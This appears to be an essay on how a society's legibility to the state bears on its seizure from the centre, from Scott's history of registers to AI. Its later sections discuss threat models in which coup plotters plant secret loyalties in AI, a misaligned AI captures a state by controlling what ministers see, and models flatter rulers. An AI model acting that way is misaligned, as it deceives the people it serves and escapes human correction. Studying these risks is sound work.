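# The legibility of society to the state as a condition for central capture

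## What legibility and central capture mean

In political science, legibility is the degree to which a ruler can identify, count, locate and compare the people, property and activity in a territory. James C. Scott popularised the term in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used it for what censuses, surnames, land maps and standard measures have in common, which is that each lets an official who has never visited a place work out what is there and who is responsible for it. Legibility helps a government to tax, conscript and vaccinate, but this does not establish whether it also makes a society easier to seize from the centre.

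Two officials must each collect a land tax from a village. The first knows little more than the village's name. He doesn't know who farms which field or what the hay is worth, and the people who do know would pay more tax if they told him. He has to ask the headman for a figure, which he cannot check. The second official has a complete register of every plot, its area, and the person who owes tax on it. He can assess the village from his desk without the headman's help, and if he falls ill, a colleague who has never heard of the village can send out the bills.

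Scott calls people like the headman "local trackers". In *The Trouble with the View from Above*, an essay for Cato Unbound, he adds that an outsider with no other source of information can be manipulated by whichever tracker he relies on. Garfias and Sellars (2024), in *Fiscal legibility and state development*, base a theory of centralization on the same gap in knowledge between outsiders and locals. In their theory, a ruler who cannot observe local wealth himself governs through local elites and lets them keep part of the revenue and much of the control. Better information lets him check on these elites and makes it worthwhile to replace them with his own agents. Once he has agents in the provinces, he also has a reason to fund censuses and tax offices, if only to monitor the agents.

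Their test case is colonial Mexico, where miners began refining silver with mercury in the 1550s. The process used up mercury in a known ratio to the silver it produced. Because the Spanish Crown had a monopoly on mercury, it could estimate each district's silver output from its own mercury sales. Garfias and Sellars find that mining districts then moved faster than others from the encomienda, which was rule through local intermediaries, to the corregimiento, whose officials the Crown hired and fired.

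Headmen still play a part in taxation. VoxDev's *Tax capacity*, a digest of research on taxation, reports that city chiefs in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, outperformed state tax agents because they knew more about who the taxpayers were. But headmen do not necessarily act in the villagers' interest. Scott concedes that local knowledge often goes together with local domination.

### Standards, registers and opacity

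A complete register depends on standardization, which means making people and things fit uniform names, units and categories so that an official far away can record and compare them. The Cato Unbound essay gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call a certain road the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and four other nearby towns each have a Durham Road too. These names work for the people who live there, but an ambulance dispatcher needs an unambiguous one, "Route 77".

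Strictly, a register is a continuously updated official list of persons, property or firms. A cadastre is an official map and list of land parcels that names the person liable for tax on each. Scott compares the cadastral map to a still photograph of a river's current, because heirs divide fields and owners sell them, and the map becomes inaccurate unless clerks keep correcting it. The illegible periphery consists of the people, places and activities that central records do not cover, whether because of geography, custom or choice.

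Alston and Carugati, in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (2026), distinguish privacy, the protected sphere in which people act outside the state's full view, from opacity, the extent to which their affairs actually escape that view at a given time. They separate the two because privacy law does not settle how much a state sees. Privacy and legibility are opposite ends of a scale, and opacity is a society's position on it. A country with weak privacy law and widespread encryption can occupy the same position as one with stricter law and less encryption.

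They also think opacity is falling, and falling faster. If O(t) is the level of opacity at time t, they claim that dO/dt and d²O/dt² are both negative. Their reason for the first claim is that a later government can easily loosen restrictions on the state that were too tight, but if courts or legislatures restrict the state too little, the data it gathers in the meantime remain. Their reason for the second is that new surveillance tools arrive at ever shorter intervals. But O has no unit, so the derivatives indicate only the direction of change, and nobody can estimate their size.

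Alston and Carugati define legibility as what the state can reliably observe "and act upon". The narrower definition, which covers only identifying, counting, locating and comparing, is more useful for thinking about capture. If legibility includes the power to act, legible societies are easier to control by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim that they are.

### Capture, and Mann's two kinds of power

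Central capture means taking effective rule over a society by seizing its central institutions and systems. The capturer may be an incumbent who removes the limits on their office, a group of coup-makers who displace the government from inside the state, or a foreign occupier who takes over the offices along with the territory. It may also be an AI system that comes to direct those institutions and systems while nobody can correct it or switch it off. There are many historical cases of the first three, but no AI system has yet captured a state. Any of the human capturers could also use AI as a tool.

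The AI discussed here is mostly the large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers by having the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Given a letter and a question about it, the model writes an answer, so it can extract names, dates and opinions from material that nobody formatted for a database.

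The power someone gains by capturing a state depends on what the state could already do. Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. Mann, a sociologist, illustrates the difference with Lewis Carroll's Queen of Hearts, whom he calls the Red Queen. She can have anyone beheaded on command, so her despotic power is unlimited, but she can only enforce the order on people close at hand. Mann combines the two dimensions to define four ideal types of state, which real states only approximate.

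| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Rome, Assyria) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Legibility is the informational part of infrastructural power. When a modern democracy is captured, then, it moves down the right-hand column. The state keeps its reach, but the people in charge no longer have to negotiate.

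Mann gives some reason to doubt that the move is easy. He thought politicians and officials in the democracies of his day had little ability to overturn the basic rules without a formidable social movement behind them. He also suspected that despotic power had somewhat reduced the reach of the Nazi and Soviet states, since neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain did. On that view, capturing a state may weaken it. But he also expected strong infrastructure to make despotic power over individuals and marginal groups more likely, even where dominant groups stay safe. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), which applies his terms to the United States, goes further and warns that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime.

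### The five steps

A file in an office does nothing for a captor by itself. Five things have to happen first: recording, reading, joining, transfer and enforcement.

*Recording* means that a trace exists. It fails when a cash sale leaves no written record or when the record is false. Scott notes that where villages paid tax collectively, local officials had every reason to understate acreage and population.

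The next step is *reading*, which turns the trace into a statement about an identifiable person or thing. If the trace is a tape of a telephone call, a reading of it might be "the caller is the baker's daughter and she will be at the meeting on Friday." For most of history this step failed because there were too few readers. An official from Paris could do little with a deed in a provincial language, and no police force could listen to every tape it made. Machine reading, the use of AI to do this work on text, speech and images, has renewed interest in the step. A reading can still be wrong. Scott observes that an error in an official document can outweigh and outlast an unreported truth, which is bad for the person concerned and doesn't help a captor find his actual opponents.

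*Joining* happens when statements about the same person are brought together in a central system. It depends on record linkage, which means deciding that entries in different data sets refer to the same person or thing. When Spanish officials gave Filipinos new surnames, their registers rarely noted the old ones, so people often could not be matched to their earlier property and tax records. Rivalry between agencies can also hinder linkage. Alston and Carugati point out, however, that the division of the state into agencies can also make joining easier. Many state actors have overlapping access to common data, so a rule that binds one agency does not bind another that can open the same file, and records can be joined without anyone having decided that they should be.

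*Transfer* is the step at which a new holder proves able to run the system. Registers differ most sharply from people at this step, because a headman takes his knowledge with him when he leaves. Scott describes the ideal tax record as one that a new official can grasp and administer from the papers in his office. Such a record is as useful to an occupier as to a civil service. Transfer fails if the staff burn the files, withhold the passwords or walk out, or if a foreign supplier cuts off the software. Legal limits on collection are a weaker obstacle than they look, because a later holder still inherits what earlier and perhaps better-trusted holders gathered. Alston and Carugati note that when the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 curtailed the bulk collection of telephone records, the records already assembled stayed where they were.

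The last part is *enforcement*, the holder's ability to act on what the system shows. Okunogbe's *Becoming Legible to the State* describes a randomized experiment in Liberia that put owners' names and photographs of their property on tax notices. Payment rose from 2 percent to over 8 percent, but only when the notice also stated the penalties for not paying. Even then, about nine in ten of the owners the state had identified did not pay.

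Because the steps form a chain, modest failures at each step can add up. Suppose that recording, reading, joining and enforcement each work for nine people in ten, and that transfer works perfectly. If the failures are independent, the captor reaches 0.9⁴ of the population, or about two thirds. If they all fall on the same people, such as those with no fixed address and no bank account, he reaches nine tenths, and the missing tenth is a recognizable group that he may decide to ignore. If they fall mostly on organized opponents, who have the strongest motive to hide, the share of the population he reaches is a poor measure of how secure he is.

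### Necessary, sufficient or cheaper

People who say that legibility "enables" capture may mean any of three things.

They may mean that nobody can capture a society without legibility. A single clear case of someone seizing and holding an illegible society would refute this. Mann's imperial states look like such cases, and Scott himself grants that a state's ignorance "may not be fatal" while all it wants is some grain and a few conscripts. He thinks ignorance becomes disabling when a ruler wants to change how people live and work. Whether legibility is necessary therefore depends largely on what "effective rule" means. It is not necessary for collecting regular tribute, but if effective rule means reaching into every household, legibility is necessary almost by definition and the claim is uninformative.

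People who call legibility a condition for central capture may mean that it is sufficient, so that someone will sooner or later capture any legible society. Legible societies that stay free for a long time are evidence against this, and the democracies in Mann's table are the obvious candidates. A defender can always answer that they have not been captured yet, so nobody can test the claim unless it includes a time limit. Scott's account of the great disasters of state planning doesn't support the claim either. He held that such a disaster needed four things together: a legible society, an ideology of total redesign, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. Legibility supplied only the capacity. Capture differs from disastrous planning, but it is hard to see why it should need fewer conditions.

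The modest version of the claim is that legibility makes central capture easier. A captor with good records needs fewer informers, soldiers and bargains with headmen. Scott's wording fits this version best. He writes that the Amsterdam registers the Nazi occupiers used to find the city's Jews show how legibility "merely amplifies" a state's capacity for discriminating intervention. "Merely" is a strange word for that example, because a large enough reduction in the effort an intervention takes can determine whether anyone attempts it.

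The claim that good records make a captor's work easier could be tested by comparing two places with similar armies and similar opposition but unequal records. It would count against the claim if the captor of the well-recorded place needed as many collaborators, took as long to find his enemies and raised no more revenue. Such pairs are rare because places with good registers also tend to have good roads, literate clerks and a population used to obeying letters from the government, each of which helps a captor independently. Evidence that being visible makes people harder to govern would also weaken the claim. Alston and Carugati argue that past some threshold, surveillance erodes the trust that voluntary compliance depends on.

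Legibility probably helps more with holding power than with seizing it. Coup-makers need the barracks and the ministries on the first morning. Records such as the land register matter later, when they want to collect taxes or find out who organized a strike.

### Which evidence bears on which step

Historical theories like Scott's cover all five steps but can seldom show which of them produced the outcome in a given case. The argument that AI makes a whole society capturable is mainly about reading and joining. Tests of how well machines interpret documents measure only reading, not whether the police have the documents.

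Cross-country statistics are most informative about recording, because researchers can count censuses and registers. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, in *No taxation without informational foundation*, combine such statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile and conclude that states with accurate information later develop more capacity to tax. This connects recording to enforcement by a government already in place, but does not cover transfer. Formal models usually take the ruler's information as given and work out what he would do with it, so they are informative about enforcement and cost.

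Experiments such as the one in Liberia can separate the effect of being seen from the effect of being made to pay, which hardly any other method can do. Surveillance systems in use show whether joining works in practice. Data on cash and digital payments and studies of people who know they are being watched both bear on recording, because they show how much of life leaves a trace once people have a reason to prevent it. The direct evidence on transfer comes almost entirely from cases where occupiers or coup-makers obtained another government's files.

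## Scott's history of state records and of people beyond their reach

Scott became interested in state records by studying people who avoid them. He wanted to know why states so often come into conflict with people who move around, such as nomads, runaway serfs and the slash-and-burn farmers of the Southeast Asian hills. Governments kept trying to settle these people, mostly without success, and he came to see the attempts as part of a larger effort to find out who lived where and what they had. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) follows that effort mainly among people who stayed put. Scott returned to the hill farmers in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009).

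### Measures that only insiders understood

In eighteenth-century France the *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. Scott, drawing on the historian Witold Kula, argues that local measures suited the people who used them. An Irish family that lived on milk and potatoes would describe a holding as a farm of one cow or two, because they could judge from the number of cows, but not from the acreage, whether it would feed them.

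Local measures also gave lords a way to raise rents. Custom fixed the number of bushels a peasant owed, so lords enlarged the bushel. Kula estimates that the bushel used for the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. A lord who insisted on heaped bushels instead of level ones could raise his rents by 25 percent.

This was a security problem for the Crown, because ministers who couldn't compare grain prices between regions reacted late to shortages, and hungry crowds were among the greatest threats to the king. But the right to set measures was worth money to the nobility and clergy, so they repeatedly defeated attempts to make measures uniform. The metric system was eventually adopted because long-distance traders needed common units, educated and popular opinion favoured them, and the revolutionary government and then Napoleon had the power to impose them. Even so, many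 people marked the old units on their new metre sticks.

One contributor to Cato Unbound's debate on the book stresses that such projects rested on coercion, and that people mostly disliked them because they saw that the purpose was central control. This is largely right about surnames and land surveys but less convincing about measures. The commoners' petitions to the Estates General of 1789 consistently asked for equal measures, while those of the clergy and nobility did not address the matter. Peasants who had lost out when lords set the size of the bushel expected to gain from a royal standard.

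### Land and names

Land customs were harder to record than bushels. To show why, Scott imagines a village based on practices he knew from Southeast Asia. When a storm brings down a tree, the trunk goes to the family that planted it, the branches to the immediate neighbours, and the leaves and twigs to any poorer villager who carries them off. Each family farms its own plots in the main season, but the village redistributes the plots every seven years, and all the fields become common land after the harvest. The villagers have no trouble with these rules, but a tax office needs a single owner for each plot, and none of the village's plots has one.

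Under Napoleon, a deputy named Lalouette proposed to collect France's rural customs, classify them and make them law. Customs varied even from farm to farm, so choosing which to record would have favored some villagers over others. Officials who wanted one national law of property also saw the plan as a mortal threat to that goal, and it failed. Most states instead changed landholding until a map could represent it. They gave each parcel a single legal owner, who could use, sell or bequeath it and owed the tax on it.

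Changing the land itself took longer than changing the law. Before the First World War, a Russian peasant household might farm ten or fifteen scattered strips, which reformers tried to replace with consolidated farms. Some peasants registered a consolidation but kept farming their old strips. When war came, the government still didn't know how much grain or how many draft animals it could reasonably demand, so its demands ruined some farmers while others hoarded.

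Scott's rule of thumb is that cadastres came early where a powerful state faced a weak society and late where society was well organized. The French aristocracy and clergy blocked a national survey in 1679. Conquerors met less resistance, and often mapped a colony before their own country. Ireland, which William Petty surveyed after Cromwell's conquest, may have been the first case. If Scott's rule is right, central power led to good land records at least as much as it resulted from them, which makes it harder to measure a cadastre's effect on a state.

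Permanent surnames spread in a similar way. A tax collector in medieval England might find that nine in ten men shared six first names, so clerks added a trade, a place or a nickname to a man's name, often without his knowledge. When Florence attempted a census in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. In his Cato Unbound essay, Scott treats the spread of surnames as a sensitive measure of how far a state's reach had grown.

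In the Philippines, the Spanish governor Narciso Clavería did the same by decree in 1849. He issued an alphabetical catalogue of surnames and gave each town a few pages of it, so whole towns had surnames starting with the same letter. He expected the resulting list of taxpayers to cost up to 20,000 pesos and bring in at least 100,000 a year. To enforce the new names, he forbade priests and officials to accept any document that used a different one.

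### How the records changed what they described

Clavería's ban shows how a record can change the people it describes. When courts and offices accept only the recorded category, people have a reason to fit it. Scott thinks many English surnames existed only in the clerks' rolls until inheritance began to depend on them, which gave eldest sons good reason to use their fathers' surnames.

People also change their behavior to escape a record. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury could make up the loss by raising the rate per window, but the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

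Some records redistributed power among the people they covered. In India the British "permanent settlement" made whoever paid the land tax a full owner, and millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary rights. In the Mekong Delta a few Vietnamese clerks who understood French title deeds became landlords of entire villages. The records let outsiders understand the land without a local guide, but villagers now needed someone to explain the paperwork, as would any new government that wanted to use it.

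The land records a new government inherits may also be inaccurate. Scott thinks the gap between ownership on paper and ownership in practice is probably widest during turmoil and revolt. Those are also the times when the land office is most likely to have just come under new control.

### The forest, practical knowledge and the four conditions

Scott uses German forestry to show what simplification destroys. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber but had only a rough idea of how much they owned. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking side by side through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a matching nail in every tree, and subtracting the leftover nails of each colour from the starting number gave a count of trees by size. Mathematicians worked out how much timber a standard tree of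 each size contained, and the foresters could then use tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

The foresters then replanted the forest to match the tables, with one species, all the same age, in straight rows without undergrowth. Peasants lost their grazing and medicines at once. The first rotation, which could take eighty years, grew very well because the new trees lived off soil the old mixed forest had built up. After two or three generations of pure spruce, output had fallen by 20 to 30 percent. The foresters had cleared away the dead wood and driven off the insects and birds that kept the soil fertile, none of which the tables recorded.

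DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, reasonably asks why Scott didn't begin with the English agricultural revolution, in which systematic experiment led to good and sustainable farming, rather than the forest. The forest example shows one way simplification can go wrong, but not how often it does. Scott admits that it also has a weakness as a model of society, since trees don't flee, cheat the assessor or revolt.

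Scott calls the knowledge that planners miss *métis*, a Greek word for skill that comes only from long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks. He illustrates it with the work-to-rule strike, in which workers follow every regulation and production nearly stops, because the factory normally depends on unwritten improvisations. DeLong recognizes the argument as Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, that the relevant knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and no planner can assemble it. He complains that Scott barely credits Hayek.

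Captured files don't contain métis, so a captor may know the name and address of every engineer at the power station and still be unable to run it. But some captors need little from the people they rule. From Stalin's point of view, Soviet collective farms were a success, even though they were a disaster for the peasants. DeLong quotes Scott's verdict that the farms were bad at farming but let the state choose the crops, fix rural wages, take the grain and break the countryside politically.

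Scott attributes schemes this deadly to a combination of four conditions: legibility, an ideology of total redesign, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society. He calls legibility an unremarkable tool of government, as necessary to welfare and citizenship as to despotism. The ideology, which he names "high modernism", is an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific principles. War, revolution or depression usually gives authoritarian rulers the chance to impose it. He thinks the same ideology could lead to useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens.

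*Authoritarian High Modernism*, the book's third chapter, lists only three conditions because Scott merges legibility and the ideology into a single aspiration to put society in order. The longer list is better for thinking about capture because it separates the ability to intervene from the wish to do so. It allows for a country that keeps excellent records for generations while nobody in power wants to remake it.

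The conditions can also hold to different degrees. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved five million farmers and their families into planned villages, often on poor soil and far from their fields. According to DeLong's summary of Scott, the state's relative weakness and the farmers' flight, smuggling and foot-dragging limited the damage.

### People who stayed out of reach

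*The Art of Not Being Governed* describes the valley kingdoms of Southeast Asia from the perspective of the hill peoples. The kingdoms depended on wet rice and the labour of the people who grew it. Scott argues that many hill peoples were descendants of those who had escaped the valleys' taxes, conscription and slavery, and that their way of life made them hard to recapture. Steep terrain made expeditions expensive. Shifting cultivation let households move before a tax collector returned. They could leave cassava and other root crops in the ground, where a collector would have to dig for them. Many hill people spoke several languages and could change their ethnic affiliation, so a king's officials had trouble establishing who belonged to whom. In a letter to Cato Unbound, the political theorist Jacob Levy notes that the book mentions similar refuges in the Atlas, the Alps and the Appalachians.

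In *Against the Grain* (2017) Scott applied the same reasoning to the earliest states, which taxed cereals such as wheat and barley. Grain grows above ground and ripens at about the same time, so a collector who arrives at the harvest can see the whole crop, measure and divide it, and cart it away to store. Root crops are hidden underground, and people pick many legumes a few at a time over a long season. Economists have since put the idea into formal models. Scott also stresses that people grew cereals for thousands of years before any state taxed them, so a visible crop made such states possible but not inevitable.

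Scott thought the upland argument stopped being useful around the middle of the twentieth century, because railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and later information technology had overcome the distance and terrain that protected the hills. Most of these technologies help a state get troops and messages to a place, but the state still needs someone to tell it whom to arrest there. Their spread therefore doesn't imply that every refuge disappeared at the same time. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott had called illegibility a resource that people could still rely on. His examples included the Casbah of Algiers, where the independence movement held out against the French, and the bazaar politics that helped bring down the Shah of Iran, both from the decades after 1945.

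Historians have questioned whether the hill peoples were fugitives. In his 2010 review of the book, *A Zone of Refuge in Southeast Asia?*, Victor Lieberman, a historian of Burma, doubted that the documents support flight from the valleys on the scale Scott's argument requires. The dispute is hard to settle because people who flee officials leave few records, so evidence would be scarce even if Scott were right. Uplands with no strong state nearby would make a useful comparison. If people there planted the same crops and lived in the same loosely organized groups, altitude and soil would explain the pattern without flight from tax collectors. Even then, Scott could claim that living this way made people hard to govern, whatever their ancestors' reasons, and the question of capture depends only on that narrower claim.

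### Local notables and the many senses of "legible"

DeLong's *Perhaps. And Sometimes*, published in Cato Unbound, disputes the assumption that people are safer when the state cannot see them. He cites a letter of 542 in which the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were drawing soldiers away from their duties to serve as enforcers on private estates. Anoup, a tenant of one such landlord, Flavius Apion, wrote to beg for mercy after his cattle had died and he had borrowed 15 gold coins. He called himself a slave, although he was legally free. The emperor was too far away and knew too little to help him.

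One grovelling letter is weak evidence, and DeLong admits that nobody knows what Anoup thought. But Scott's own material supports the objection. French lords were able to enlarge their bushels because of the Crown's ignorance. During a severe famine in Scott's imaginary village, the council refuses food to women who have married in and have no children yet. Scott accepts that custom can be cruel, so the objection weakens a romantic reading of his book more than it weakens the book itself.

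Flavius Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. He was one of the men who profited from the emperor's inability to see what was happening in the countryside, and he used soldiers the treasury had paid for. So illegibility may protect a society from a tyrant in the capital while making it easier for powerful families to take over the state piece by piece.

Another objection is that the word "legible" covers too many different things. Scott uses it for a census total, a person's name and address, a street plan that a stranger can follow and a forest planted in rows. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, extends it to advertising profiles. He cites a 2019 survey in which 27 percent of Facebook users felt that the company's categories misrepresented them and another 11 percent had no category, and he counts both groups as illegible to Facebook. But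 a company that guesses someone's tastes wrongly has misread its records, whereas a state has no records to read for a peasant who appears on no list.

The differences between kinds of legibility matter in Scott's example of occupied Amsterdam, where the city's statistics office drew a map in 1941 with one dot for every ten Jews. The police could use the map to pick out a district, but they needed the lists of residents to find a particular family. A captor can't always substitute one kind of legibility for another, so it's risky to call a society simply "more legible" than it was. The objection does less harm to Scott's history, because in nearly all his cases a uniform system lets an outsider manage without a local guide. He assumed that outsiders need that uniformity, but machines that can read ordinary letters and conversations cast doubt on that assumption.

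### What Scott claims about seizing the centre

Scott's most general statement is that "legibility is a condition of manipulation", and that a state needs more legibility to intervene more deeply. This is a claim about what a government can do to its population, and his examples include vaccination and literacy campaigns. He comes closest to a claim about capture when he says that a legible society is likely to give new advantages to those at the top who can read its records. Those advantages would make control of the state more valuable, but he doesn't argue that legibility makes control easier to gain.

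In several of Scott's cases, rulers seized power before society was legible to the state. The Bolsheviks took over a country whose government didn't know how much its farms could yield, and they still didn't know when they requisitioned grain during the civil war. They collectivized the farms later. Scott thinks Rosa Luxemburg's comparison of revolution to a flood that nobody could direct describes the Bolsheviks' rise better than Lenin's plan for a disciplined party does.

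Louis Napoleon's coup of 1851 met resistance in the crowded working-class districts of Paris, where the streets were tangled. From 1853 his prefect, Baron Haussmann, drove boulevards through the city and linked those districts to the barracks. The boulevards came too late to help Louis Napoleon take power, but Haussmann designed them to help him keep it. In 1871, after Louis Napoleon had fallen, the army of the new regime at Versailles used them to retake Paris from the Commune, the city's insurgent government.

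Scott chose these cases to explain why grand schemes fail, so they are not a representative sample of seizures of power. They still show that someone can take the centre of an illegible country. Amsterdam is his clearest example of records that existed before the captor arrived. The German army conquered the Netherlands without needing the population registry, but the registry mattered for what the occupiers did next.

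## The argument that AI makes a whole society capturable

If machines can read ordinary letters and conversations, a state may no longer need much of the standardization that Scott described. Several works on AI contain parts of an argument that whoever controls such machines could control an entire society. The full argument has five premises, one for each of the five steps.

1. *Recording:* most of what people do now leaves a trace.
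2. *Reading:* AI can read all of these traces cheaply, whatever form they take.
3. *Joining:* someone can combine the results into a single picture of each person.
4. *Transfer:* control of the combined system can pass to a new holder.
5. *Enforcement:* AI can do the work of the officials and soldiers whose refusal once limited rulers.

If all five premises hold, whoever controls the central systems could find the people who resist and deal with them without many willing helpers. The first three premises are empirical claims about the present, so researchers can test them now. The fourth is also empirical, but the evidence for it is historical, and the fifth is mostly a forecast.

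### Recording, reading and joining

Alston and Carugati assert the first premise when they write that most of a citizen's daily activity generates detailed personal data, which companies hold and the state can buy or subpoena. They describe this but don't measure it. A phone records where its owner went on Friday evening, but usually not what she said to her sister over dinner, and a captor may care more about the conversation.

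The second premise is that AI lowers the cost of using state power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let leaders use these powers fully, for example by watching more people or by enforcing laws selectively against opponents. If a police force recorded a million hours of telephone calls a year, it would need more than 550 full-time listeners to hear every call once, assuming each worked the American average of about 1,800 hours a year. A program that transcribes and summarizes the calls would remove the need for those listeners, though some of its summaries may be wrong.

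*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, extends the premise. It argues that people no longer have to create legibility by hand, and that nobody has to look at the result because other software can act on it.

Alston and Carugati also assert the third premise, listing "pervasive cross-dataset linkage" among the features of the digital era. They give examples of records crossing legal boundaries. American investigators sometimes construct a second trail of evidence to hide that a lead came from surveillance, which another agency may have carried out for foreign intelligence. A lawsuit in Oregon alleges that the state police let federal immigration authorities query state databases for years, despite a state law meant to prevent such cooperation. These examples show that records pass between agencies, but the argument depends on the state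 having a combined picture of everyone, and looking up one person in another agency's database does not provide that.

### Why records accumulate

Records can pile up even in a country whose courts and legislature take privacy seriously, because mistakes in the state's favour last longer than mistakes in favour of privacy. Alston and Carugati call this asymmetry a ratchet, and it underlies their claim that opacity is falling. Suppose the courts and legislature correct ten surveillance practices, going one unit too far towards privacy in five cases and stopping one unit short in the other five. If later governments undo only the excess in the first five and nobody revisits the rest, society ends up five units more visible than if every correction had been exact, even though the corrections were unbiased.

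Mistakes that make society too visible to the state last partly because they are corrected late. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act became law in October 2001, and by 2006 the government was using it to collect telephone records in bulk. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme. By then a secret court had reauthorized it more than thirty times. Congress replaced it in 2015 with a narrower scheme, part of which still produced over 434 million call records in 2018. What police and prosecutors do with the data before a correction is usually not reversed. Surveillance programmes also acquire budgets and suppliers, which makes them hard to repeal.

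Alston and Carugati chose these cases to illustrate the ratchet, and all of them come from one country, so they can't show how often it operates. Old records also lose value. A list of telephone calls from 2006 is a poor guide to who might organize a protest twenty years later. The ratchet is most dangerous with facts that don't change, such as a person's ancestry or former membership of a party, because a later captor can use them however old the file is.

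### Who has to take over the systems

The fourth premise is unnecessary when the person seizing power is an incumbent, because he already has the staff, the passwords and a legal right to many of the files. His problem is to stop other people from restraining him. Forethought describes a hypothetical head of state who puts all of the country's most advanced AI under a new agency and keeps exclusive access for himself. His party wins elections with AI-designed campaigns, while he uses the systems to watch the population and prosecute selected opponents. Eventually he dissolves the legislature, without ever having had to take over someone else's records.

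Forethought describes how coup plotters might take over AI systems by hacking them or by building in a secret loyalty, a hidden aim of serving one person. But these scenarios mostly concern military systems, and plotters who seize power with autonomous weapons don't need a population register. Even conventional coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

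The report gives good reasons to worry about who controls military AI, but says much less about whether a new holder could run a joined system of records. In the legibility argument, that part of the fourth premise is an assumption.

The remaining possible captor is a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It may not have to take over anything, because if ministers already learn about the country from its summaries, it has the files and the ministers' attention before anyone notices a problem.

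### Replacing the people who can refuse

The fifth premise has the most developed supporting argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served their citizens largely because they depended on those citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers. A government that needs an educated workforce and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. This dependence may be a more important check on the state than elections, though it is less visible.

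Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its people. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if AI systems come to produce much of a country's output, because the government could then live on taxing that output. The comparison is less convincing for countries that are already democratic. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

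This scenario also changes why a state would want legibility. Scott's tax collectors needed to know what each household produced. A government funded by taxes from a few AI companies could ignore most people's incomes, but it would still want to know who was planning a riot.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government is limited by its dependence on soldiers and police. It can't do too much harm to them or to the communities they come from, since they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders. AI could replace many of these people while making surveillance more accurate and more extensive, perhaps enough for the state to stop a protest before it gathered force. This could happen without anyone planning it, because governments compete with foreign rivals, want cheaper administration and like the idea of officials who take no bribes and build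 no following of their own. Kulveit and colleagues add the condition that the AI systems be "successfully controlled".

Forethought applies the same reasoning to deliberate seizures of power. Even dictators rely on other people, whose loyalty they have to earn and keep. AI staff could be loyal to one person from the start, including in bodies such as electoral commissions that exist to check the executive. One of the report's examples of human refusal is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when two senior officials at the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. But a third official carried out the order, so refusal made the dismissal politically damaging without preventing it. More than 200 coups also succeeded with human soldiers between 1950 and 2010, which suggests that the check AI would remove, though important, often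 fails.

AI staff might refuse more reliably than people do. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and not to help with coups. If that worked, every copy of a system would refuse to help a president cancel an election. But Davidson and his co-authors worry that leaders would press for systems that put their orders first, especially in a war or another emergency, and that the law may be unclear in the crisis where it matters. The fifth premise depends on both what the systems can do and whom they obey. Forethought's scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Both were far beyond what existed when the report appeared in April 2025.

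### Who can read the reader

A ruler who learns about his country from a model has much more information than the official who had to ask the headman, but he too depends on a source he can't easily check. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* argues more generally that automated legibility makes the world legible to someone or something, but "not to the person who actually is in charge".

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) finds the same problem in imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide while the people who handled their information acquired much of the power to govern. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. Niu thinks Zhao Gao wanted to find out who would put loyalty before the truth and to show everyone that honesty would be punished.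 Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried urgent military documents gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first, so they could influence policy without falsifying anything.

Software that ranks documents for a minister has a similar influence over what he treats as urgent. Niu also cites research showing that language models tend to agree with views a user has stated, even when those views are wrong. They do this because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. A ruler convinced that a province is disloyal might therefore get a report that agrees with him.

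Niu looks for signs of the problem in cross-country data from 2016 to 2024. Countries with more capable and more digitized administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. This could mean that capable governments deal with failures out of public view, as Niu suggests, or that they have fewer failures. Niu presents the analysis only as a plausibility check, and it doesn't measure whether anyone in government misunderstood what an AI system was doing.

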